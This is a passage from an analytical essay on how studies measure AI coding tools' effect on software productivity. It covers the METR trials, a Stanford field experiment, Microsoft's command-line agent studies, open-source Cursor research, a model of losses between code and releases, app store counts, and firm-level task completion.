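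| Problem | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers did unrelated work while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken | Too small if they counted the agent's whole running time; too large if they forgot brief check-ins |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them | Too small if they gave up on the longest tasks |
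| Code quality, documentation and tests differed between the two conditions | Either way, depending on which version was better |
| Some developers picked tasks that suit agents | The time saving may be real, but it overstates the gain in value if they would otherwise have done something more useful |

### How far the missing tasks could move the estimate

The claim that selection hides a bigger gain depends on developers being able to tell in advance where AI will help, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. In early 2025 they were wrong even about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. If their predictions were still useless later that year, the tasks they withheld would be no more suited to AI than the ones they submitted, and leaving them out would do little to bias the estimate.

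A pseudonymous blogger, TFD (2026), analysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimates that AI saved 6% of the time over the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the forecasts seem to have contained some information by then. The evidence isn't strong, because TFD tried different cut-offs, leaned towards those with larger differences, and gives no confidence intervals.

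TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer. The largest was a saving of 25%. (The method pulls individual estimates towards the average, which helps to stop one person's lucky streak from looking like a talent for AI.)

To see how much selection could matter, TFD supposes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and that the missing ones are near the top of the range in the data. It then puts the average saving at 20%, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Tasks with high expectations gained about 7 percentage points more than the others. If the missing half of tasks would have gained 7 points more than the observed half, the average saving rises from 6% to about 9.5%, and the most-helped developer's saving rises from 25% to about 28.5%. If that developer stands in for the missing half of developers, the average of the two is about 19%.

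That adjustment is deliberately generous, and it raises the saving from 6% to 20%. Half is probably too large a share to leave out, since METR says that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. But the adjustment can only use gains as large as those in the data, and the tasks people withheld may be unlike anything they submitted. Suppose the developer with the 20-hour issue submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 6%, and withholds one task that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All eleven would take 40 hours without AI and 20.8 hours with it, a saving of 48%. METR's regression gives every task equal weight regardless of length, so it would show a saving of about 23% if he had submitted them all, which means that one withheld task changes the estimate more than all of TFD's assumptions do.

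The 20 hours are his forecast of how long the task would have taken by hand, which nobody measured. Without AI he might have left the issue open, in which case he gained a feature but saved no time.

Late-2025 tools probably saved experienced developers between nothing and a fifth of the time on short tasks they were still willing to do by hand. The gain was probably larger on the tasks they withheld, but the trial did not measure it. METR says only that developers were likely sped up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. People's own estimates are far higher, with a median of three times the speed in a later METR survey, but the first trial became famous for the gap between such estimates and measured times.

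### Newer trials that avoid the refusals

METR's February post lists several ways to continue. METR could run shorter experiments and pay more, give everybody the same task, or randomise people instead of tasks. Randomising people stops them from choosing which of their tasks to submit for randomisation. But anyone assigned to work without AI would have to do everything by hand, so even more people would refuse to join. The trial would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

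Bennett and colleagues (2026), a team at Stanford University, avoided the refusals by not telling participants which AI tools they would have until they logged in. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, they registered a one-day experiment, held in early August 2026, with employees of a major IT services firm based in India. They randomised 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning. One group then got no AI. A second got GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and a third also got the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.

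The participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks that added features to an internal document-management application. Its source code had never been online, so neither the participants nor the models could have seen it. Participants could submit code as often as they liked and saw only how many hidden tests it passed. In one block they got a formal specification for each task. In the other they got the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague described what was needed, and had to work out the requirements from that. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less with the transcripts, but had published no results by early December 2026.

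The results, when they arrive, won't directly show how much time AI saves on a task, because the team measured the share of points people earned in a fixed time. The trial included people from sales and marketing who don't normally write code, but the team never placed them in the group without AI and counts their score without it as zero, so any working code they produce will register as a gain from AI. The team also dropped the tasks that the strongest model solved at the first attempt when given the specification. This makes sense for studying human skill, but it leaves out the tasks where a good agent saves the most time. The surprise removal of AI may instead exaggerate the gain relative to a comparison with the past, because employees who had got used to Copilot could do worse without it than they would have done before they ever had it.

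METR's next trial, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no group working without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, so nobody could refuse to take part for that reason. Counting only active human time also avoided the question of how to log an agent's running time. But the pilot measures the gain from one model over another, and that gain might be smaller on work that doesn't have a single number to improve. Speeding up a script is close to an ideal job for an agent, since every attempt quickly gets an unambiguous score.

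A third option is to give people AI and forbid nothing. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who weren't yet using coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free access to Claude Code for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. The participants weren't software engineers, and six months is short for academic publishing. The control group was also free to use AI, so the two groups didn't differ much in their use of it. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used AI, compared with 35% of those without. A trial like this measures the effect of offering AI, and the effect on someone who actually changes how she works could be several times larger.

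It also left out people who had adopted agents by March. They produced more research than the non-adopters, but they had chosen to adopt, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the agents. METR's trial had a similar problem, except that its refusers excluded themselves. Trials have the most trouble recruiting the heaviest users of agents, whom researchers most want to study.

### What single tasks can't show about unattended work

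In each METR trial, "AI allowed" covered everything from asking a chatbot a question to leaving an agent alone for an hour. None of the trials described here randomly assigned engineers to either watch the agent or leave it unattended, so none measures the difference between interactive and unattended delegation.

Timing tasks one by one would make that difference hard to see anyway. Suppose, as before, that a cloud agent takes two hours over the export button but only ten minutes of the engineer's time, while she needs 40 minutes with an agent in her editor. If she assigns five such issues to five agents at once, she could finish them all in about two and a half hours, while doing them one after another in her editor would take three hours and twenty minutes. The gain comes from the overlap between tasks, which a trial that records each task separately doesn't measure.

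The overlap also biases the comparison. A trial that randomises tasks assumes that using AI on one task doesn't affect how long the others take. But an engineer who leaves an agent working on one issue will often start another, quite possibly one assigned to be done without AI. She does the second task while thinking about the first, and may break off to answer the agent's question. Any time this adds to the second task is recorded as time spent working without AI, which makes AI look better than it is.

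METR counted the time developers spent on their code, including changes after review, but not the reviewers' time. This leaves out a fairly small part of the work when developers write most of their own code. When an agent writes the code unattended, reading it may be most of the remaining human work, and some of that reading falls to a colleague. The firms Chen and Stratton studied lost part of their gains in code review.

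The tasks in these trials were also short. METR asked for issues that would take two hours or less, and Bennett and colleagues' participants had half an hour per task on average. Unattended agents are most attractive for bigger jobs, where a misunderstanding can also grow for longer before anyone notices it.

One comparison in Bennett and colleagues' experiment bears directly on unattended work. They had the same models attempt every task with no person involved, so they will be able to calculate how much a person adds to what the agent achieves alone. This will be useful, but it covers only some of what people contribute. The specifications and the interview transcripts both contained all the information needed to pass the tests, so, unlike the agent building the export button, no model working alone was missing a fact that only a person knew.

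## How much more code engineers merge after adopting agents

Randomised trials time one task at a time, and engineers who won't work without AI don't take part. Researchers avoid both problems by studying existing records on GitHub or in a company's own systems. These records include engineers who won't give up AI, and a month's count of merged pull requests includes work that several agents did in parallel. But adoption isn't random, so researchers have to estimate what adopters would have done without an agent.

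Engineers who adopt agents are often already busier than others, so a direct comparison would attribute that difference to the agents. Comparing adopters with their own past is misleading when deadlines, holidays or a growing project change everyone's output. Difference-in-differences, a common solution, combines the two comparisons. Suppose a team merged 100 pull requests a month before it adopted agents and 130 afterwards, while a similar team without agents went from 80 to 88. The second team grew by 10%, so the first would presumably have reached 110 anyway, and the agents account for the other 20, a gain of about 18%. This assumes that both teams would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the two grew alike before the adoption.

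### Microsoft's command-line agents

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracks how many pull requests these engineers merged. They had already used Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study measures the effect of adding command-line agents to earlier AI tools, not the effect of AI compared with working without it.

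The main estimate compares engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 to 11 January 2026 with a synthetic control, a statistical estimate of what the same engineers would have merged without the agents. To build it, the researchers took people at Microsoft who opened pull requests but never used either tool, divided them at random into ten groups, and averaged each group's daily merges. They used the 461 days before the rollout to model how the ten averages together tracked the adopters' output, then used that relationship to predict the adopters' merges over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

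Such a model could show a gain where there is none if the adopters had already been pulling ahead of everyone else. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for this by rerunning it with a false rollout date, 6 October 2025, and estimated an effect of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). That is reassuring, but it can't rule out something else that affected only the adopters, and only from January. Adopters probably cluster in particular teams, since engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. A big product push in those teams starting in January would look like an effect of the agents. The estimate would also be too high if non-adopters merged less of their own code because they spent time reviewing the adopters' extra code.

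The gain did not clearly fade. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals around the two figures overlap widely. Four months is too short to detect a slow decline, though it is long enough to detect a brief burst of enthusiasm.

### Why heavy weeks look so productive

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer with herself. In essence, their model is

log(expected merges) = engineer's usual level + that week's level + effect of using an agent on k days

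Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These estimates allow for lasting differences between people, such as skill or role, and for anything that affects the whole company in a given week, such as a holiday.

The numbers don't establish that an engineer who went from using an agent three days a week to five would merge far more. An engineer might merge one pull request on every day she writes code and open her agent on each of those days, even though it does nothing for her. A week of pure coding would give her five merges and five days of use, while a week of meetings would give her none of either. In the model, the whole difference would appear to be an effect of the agent. Weeks of heavy agent use may also contain easier tasks, which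 is why Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe the result as an association.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), an earlier study of Microsoft engineers, partly addressed this problem. It covered 16,223 engineers over 43 weeks of 2025, when they mostly used Copilot inside the editor. Its model held constant the hours each engineer spent in the code editor and the web browser, so that extra coding time in a week would not be mistaken for an effect of Copilot. Engineers still completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it. Their use of Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams predicted almost nothing about their pull requests, and their use of the coding tool barely predicted their teammates' output, which makes a general burst of enthusiasm or a team-wide deadline less likely explanations.

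Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, which Heilman and colleagues take as evidence that the engineers weren't writing more by reviewing less. But there is no obvious reason a tool that mainly helps people write code would increase reviewing, so these may just have been weeks in which people got more of everything done. The researchers acknowledge that a week of easier work or unusual motivation could still produce the pattern.

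Everyone who wrote these two papers works for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose this and concede that it may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. Some of their results favour Copilot. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, compared with 11.4% for Claude Code, although public surveys at the time generally preferred Claude Code for such work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers gave the two tools different tasks, or that Copilot CLI suits the way Microsoft works. If the mix of tasks can make one tool's apparent benefit twice that of a similar tool, it could also account for much of the difference between weeks of light and heavy use. The 24.0% estimate is the better guide because it doesn't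 depend on comparing weeks.

### Cursor and agents in open-source projects

Results from open-source software are less encouraging. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. The study matched these projects with 1,380 others that had been similarly active over the previous six months but never adopted it, and used difference-in-differences to estimate how the adopters would have developed without Cursor.

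In the first month, commits rose by 55% and lines added rose three- to fivefold. In the second month, the gain in commits shrank to 14.5%, and after that neither measure was clearly above the level expected from the matched projects.

The effects on the code lasted longer. He and colleagues ran every project through SonarQube, which inspects code without running it and warns of likely bugs, security holes and maintenance problems. It also scores cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow because of its nested conditions and loops. Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Much of the increase came from the projects getting larger, since more code has more places for something to go wrong. After adjusting for code growth, they found no detectable effect of Cursor on warnings, but it still added about 9% to complexity.

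The decline in quality is less certain than the fading of the speed gain. He et al. also tried two other standard estimation methods. One also showed a decline in quality. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters, showed no significant change in warnings (−10.5%) or complexity (−3.8%). Many of those groups had fewer than 100 projects, so this method may have missed a real effect, and He et al. advise caution.

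In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that write whole pull requests, such as Codex and Devin. (An IDE is a code editor with other programming tools built in.) Most of their projects began accepting such pull requests between April and July 2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that already used an editor-based tool such as Cursor or Copilot.

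| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents as the first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents after an editor-based tool (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

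In projects where agents were the first AI tool, output stayed higher for at least six months. In projects that had adopted an editor-based tool first, output rose slightly and then declined, and by the sixth month the estimated effects on both commits and lines of code were well below zero. Agarwal and colleagues infer that these projects had already gained most of what AI could offer them. They were also larger and more popular, so more people may have had to agree before changes were merged.

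The first group's gains may be somewhat overstated, because Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests, which left out those that tried an agent once or twice and gave up. The second group's code was already significantly more complex than the matched projects' code two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't be responsible for all of the difference in complexity.

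*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 608 open-source projects before and after the first AI chat saved in each project's files. It found no reliable change in bug-fixing work, in how often people edited tests, or in the share of automated checks that failed, which went from 29.1% to 27.4%. The study had no comparison group, so ordinary ageing of the projects could hide or imitate an effect. These measures track whether software breaks, while SonarQube's complexity score estimates how hard the code is to read, so a project's code could grow more complex for quite a while without breaking more often. The study also found the short burst of commits followed by a decline, most clearly in a subset of 114 older projects.

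### Why the gain lasted at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer two reasons why their engineers kept a gain that the Cursor projects lost. One is that the tools had improved, since their study covered the agents of 2026 and He and colleagues studied an editor from 2024 and 2025. The other is that a project's average falls as use spreads from its keenest members to less enthusiastic ones, which doesn't affect a study that follows the same engineers.

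The second reason doesn't fit the Cursor projects very well. Half of them had three contributors or fewer, so use had little room to spread from keen members to reluctant ones. He and colleagues also separately analyzed 379 projects in which the people who edited the Cursor settings had made at least 80% of the commits, and the speed gain faded there too. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which does follow individuals, also found a decline. It tracked 5,346 GitHub developers around the first detectable sign that they used Claude Code. They made about 35 extra commits in the first month, 21 in the next and 12 in the one after. Part of that drop probably comes from how developers enter the data. They enter it by making a commit, so they tend to do so in a busy month.

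Better tools are a more plausible explanation, and METR's returning developers also seemed to do better with late-2025 tools than with earlier ones. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their editors, and Agarwal and colleagues found that agents added almost nothing in 2025 to open-source projects in the same situation. If the tools explain the difference, they must have improved a great deal within a year.

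More capable models don't automatically lead to more merges, though. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared developers who switched to a newer Claude model in 2026 with others who didn't. Where Anthropic reported scores for both models, the newer one scored 5 to 18 points higher on a standard coding benchmark, but the developers who switched merged only 2.4% more pull requests a week, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The study covers a single upgrade among people who already used agents, and only the week before and after it, so it is weak evidence about the total change from Cursor in 2024 to Claude Code in 2026.

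He and colleagues suggest another reason, which seems at least as strong. They suspect that developers went through a cycle of excitement, frustration and abandonment. Open-source contributors are mostly volunteers who can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, and a settings file shows only that somebody once tried Cursor. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, the speed gain persisted. The study's models also suggest that messier code slows projects down, but cancelling Cursor's benefit would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings, far more than the researchers observed.

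In a company, managers, training and colleagues who use the same tool encourage people to keep using it. Compulsory review and dedicated testers may also stop some of the bad code that an open-source project would let in. On this reading, the Microsoft and Cursor figures differ because most people at Microsoft kept using the agent, while many people stopped using Cursor. Neither study tests this explanation directly. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the extra code, so Microsoft's engineers may have been adding complexity at the same rate as engineers elsewhere.

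### What a merged pull request records

Researchers often use merged pull requests as a measure because they are easy to count and somebody has to accept the work. How much that acceptance means depends on who gave it. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users on public GitHub projects. In 95% of cases, the person who opened the request also merged it, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. The typical wait between opening and merging was under half an hour. In such a project, a merge shows that the developer considered the job done. A merge probably means more at a company where engineers routinely review each other's code.

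This also limits what Hua's main experiment can show. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, for 19 days, and most of its users moved to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used it. Access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (−1.4 to +4.3). But about 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were already being merged within a week before the model came out, which left little room for improvement. A better model could have saved them effort or produced sounder code without changing that share.

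Some kinds of bad work raise the count. Suppose an agent builds the export button, a reviewer accepts it, and a second pull request later removes the phone numbers from the file. That counts as two merges, when a correct button would have needed only one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes written by agents, cites earlier work on 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that merging is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. It also cites a finding that people had revised nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests before accepting them, work that a count of merges leaves out.

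Heilman and colleagues checked whether engineers had raised their pull request count by splitting up their work. The gain in heavy Copilot weeks was largest (70%) for pull requests that touched seven or more files, which is good evidence against splitting. It is weaker evidence that engineers did more useful work, because AI can also turn a small job into a large change, as the 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI in METR's first trial suggest.

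Merge counts also leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing, the cost of running the agents, and engineers' work other than code, such as design or helping a new colleague. Some of the gain may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. One Microsoft engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about making larger changes "that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files. A change like that counts the same whether or not it is valuable.

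Other measures have their own gaps, and researchers haven't settled on a common set. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review published in October, found 187 different markers of productivity in 45 papers on AI coding assistants, from lines of code to stress. A typical paper used five, and only three papers measured well-being. Of the 27 papers that set out to study productivity itself, only 15 discussed any outside factor that might have influenced their results, and nearly half of the 44 factors they named came from METR's first trial.

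Results based on people's impressions were positive more often (71%) than those based on objective records (55%). Results reported only as a general tendency were also positive more often (81%) than those tested statistically (54%). These percentages are rough because Wittig and colleagues counted only the direction of each result, and several results often came from the same paper. Part of the gap between impressions and objective records may come from the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" might mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the two.

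They also found that even results on completion time, the most heavily studied outcome, can usually be compared only by whether work got faster or slower, not by how much. The gains in the two largest studies here can't be compared by size either, because Microsoft's engineers merged 24.0% more pull requests, while the Cursor projects added 28.6% more lines of code.

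## How much of the extra code becomes software people use

Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests with command-line agents, but people still had to test the changes together, decide what went into a release and get it to users. Agents do little of that work so far. Economists who follow the extra code through these later stages find that much of the gain is lost along the way, though the reason is harder to establish.

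### A model of the losses

Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a hierarchy: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the output of the stage below with more work. An engineer with ten commits still has to check that they work together and explain them to a reviewer before she has a pull request worth merging. If an agent gives her a hundred commits and she has no more time for checking, she won't get ten times as many good pull requests.

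Suppose AI multiplies one stage's output by A while the effort available at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ (theta) describes how heavily the next stage leans on what it receives. For small changes, 1% more input from below gives about θ% more output. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well extra input can make up for missing effort. If σ is high, a heap of extra code largely replaces the person who would have checked it. If σ is close to zero, code and checking work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and extra lorries stay in the yard. At exactly σ = 1, the formula reduces to A^θ.

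Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and agents produce ten times as much code, then A^ρ is 0.001, the bracket is 0.5005, and G is 0.5005^(−1/3), or about 1.26. The next stage therefore produces about 26% more. Using 1.26 as the new A gives a G of about 1.10, so the stage after that produces about 10% more.

| Code produced | One stage up | Two stages up | Three stages up |
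|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 10 times as much | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Doubling the code gives most of the available gain, and going from ten times the code to an unlimited amount adds almost nothing, because A^ρ is already close to zero. Economists call this a weak-link effect, in which the stage with the least capacity limits the whole chain. It occurs only when σ is below 1. With σ = 1 and the same θ, ten times the code would give 3.2 times the output one stage up, and output would have no ceiling.

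The formula also holds human effort fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a big simplification. An engineer whose agent writes her code will presumably spend some of the saved time on checking and releasing, so the true limit should be higher than 1.26. Tools can also skip stages. Autocomplete speeds up the writing of lines, but that benefit can shrink at each of the five stages that follow. An agent that opens its own pull request has only two stages left, so a modest improvement in pull requests can increase releases more than a very large one in typing speed.

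### What GitHub developers released

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each one who adopted a tool with a similar developer who never did, using the second developer's activity from exactly one year earlier. Both had opened a pull request on the matching date and made similar numbers of commits in the preceding weeks. The one-year gap avoids comparing adopters with people who look like non-adopters on GitHub but use AI privately. However, anything else that changed between the two years could affect the estimate.

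People also tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which can make its effect look larger than it is. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, made more commits at first, but the increase faded to nothing. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a 23% gain, some of which may be a real effect of Docker. Demirer and colleagues therefore report AI's effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when any initial burst should be over. Microsoft supplied some of the usage records, and they disclose that Musolff is a paid research consultant for the company.

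| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents add | Unattended agents add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

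Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, about 140% when interactive agents are added, and about 180% when unattended agents are added too. Releases rise by about 30%.

The totals add up effects on different people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no group of developers went through the whole sequence. The averages also count every developer equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total output on GitHub must have grown by less than the headline figures.

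The release figure is the least reliable in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 who adopted Claude Code, so it leaves out anyone who shipped their first program thanks to an agent. Results also varied a lot by tool. Claude Code's adopters published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex were 1% and 0%, with standard errors of about 8 and 4 points. A count of releases also doesn't measure what is in them. A team that releases on a fixed schedule could put three times as many features into each version and show no gain.

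#### The small step from interactive to unattended agents

Unattended agents add 34 points to commits, less than a third of what interactive agents add, but this comparison can't prove that leaving an agent alone achieves little. Demirer and colleagues credit unattended agents only with commits inside pull requests that an agent opened, and they credit interactive agents with the rest of the increase. If an engineer gives a cloud agent a bug to fix and uses the free hour to write a feature, her feature counts towards interactive agents. So does the work of a Claude Code session that she leaves running on her own computer overnight.

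Almost nobody in the data used only unattended agents. According to Microsoft's records, people who adopted one also increased their use of interactive agents about fivefold. A fair comparison of the two kinds would need some developers limited to interactive agents and others limited to unattended ones.

The measured gain from unattended agents also depends on the outcome counted. These agents add slightly more pull requests than interactive ones do, because they hand in their work by opening pull requests. But Demirer and colleagues count pull requests opened, and people may reject many of them. The researchers report no separate effect of unattended agents on releases, because the agents they studied couldn't publish one. They credit interactive agents with a 20% gain in releases, but some of the people they measured also used unattended agents, so that gain may include releases that unattended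 work made possible. The adoptions they studied ended in December 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since then.

#### How well the model fits

Demirer and colleagues estimated θ and σ from autocomplete, since it helps only with writing lines. They set A to its 228% gain in lines, applied the formula five times in a row, and found that θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25 best matched the gains they had measured at later stages. With those values, the formula gives a 9.1% gain in releases from autocomplete and a 9.5% gain from unlimited code. These estimates imply that by 2022 faster typing could add almost nothing more to releases, and that the 20% interactive agents added must have come from help at later stages.

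The measured gains from interactive agents in files, commits and pull requests were about three times what the formula predicts, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that these agents help with those stages directly. That is plausible, but the same explanation would account for almost any excess, so the agent results are only a weak test of the model.

The estimate of σ is also uncertain because it relies heavily on the drop from 228% more lines to 51% more files. AI tends to write wordier code, so part of that drop may only reflect padding. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers using autocomplete accept or reject every suggestion, but they can still accept wordy ones. The last column below ignores lines and starts from the measured gain in files, using σ = 1 and θ = 0.65.

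| Gain from autocomplete | Measured | Their fit (σ = 0.25) | Starting from files (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 51% (starting point) |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 8% |

The two versions fit about equally well, but only one has a hard ceiling. Although the shrinking gains are a finding, the claim that even unlimited code would yield only a small improvement follows mostly from the lines-of-code figure. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

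### More apps, but no more use

Released software may go unused, so Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, excluding those from large platform owners such as Apple and Google. They date the start of what they call the agentic era to February 2025.

Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that increase began in 2024, before most people had agents. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, but recovered to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

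Total use of the new apps didn't grow in any of the three large stores. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, and Chrome's kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

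Demirer and colleagues give two possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. The first is that the extra apps may not be very good. An agent can get a developer to the point of publishing without requiring her to test the app, polish it or find out what people want, and people may also pursue weaker ideas when apps are easier to build. The second is that the apps may be as good as ever, but people's attention is limited. People have no more time for apps than before, and only one app can appear first in a store's search results. New apps would then compete for the same users, however good they were.

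The ratings slightly support the second reading. If the share of new iPhone apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten still rose as long as the total number of new apps grew by more than half, and that total had probably doubled by early 2026. So more apps seem to have found a small audience while the total number of ratings stayed the same, as one would expect if a fixed amount of attention were spread across more apps.

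Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps didn't serve people's particular tastes better, since a better-suited app should attract at least a modest audience. This seems too strong, because an app that eight members of a running club use every week could be worth a lot to them and would never reach ten ratings. App stores also leave out most of what professional engineers build. The order-tracking application with its export button runs on the company's own servers, and its success would show up in renewed subscriptions.

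### Finished tasks at 718 firms

Inside companies, a better measure of output is whether teams finish the work they planned. Chen and Stratton measured this with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and link code on GitHub with calendars, staff records, AI use and Jira, a widely used system for assigning and tracking work. A Jira issue counts as resolved once the code is live. An epic is a whole project or feature made up of many issues.

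Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, not on how fast a firm is growing. That is reasonable, though a firm might also rush these steps because it plans to do a lot of development in the coming year.

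| Change after the firm adopted | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%* | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%* | +23% |
| Finished issues and epics | Small increase* | Small increase*, at most 12% |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

These gains are smaller than those on GitHub partly because they average over everyone in a firm, including engineers who rarely use the tools. The most important result is in the last row, where at most about half of the 23% gain in pull requests turned into finished work, and possibly none of it did. Finished work may still have increased, even though the increase wasn't significant. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, the formula predicts that 23% more pull requests lead to about 9% more output one stage up, and Chen and Stratton's estimates don't exclude a gain of that size.

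The researchers tested two ways the count of finished issues might miss a gain. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change in the average. Firms might also be finishing the same work with fewer people. Total employment didn't fall by more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows a fall of up to 13.8%. If a firm finished the same number of issues with 10% fewer engineers, each would be finishing 11% more, so the count could miss some gain per engineer.

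Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update that covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Whole projects can take many months, so the longer record is a better test of whether the first version's data ended too early.

### Why work piles up at review

Chen and Stratton attribute the agents' shortfall to slower reviews and more code sent back for changes. Reviewers also left more comments. The French site Developpez.com reports in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* that review time rose 49% and requests for changes nearly doubled.

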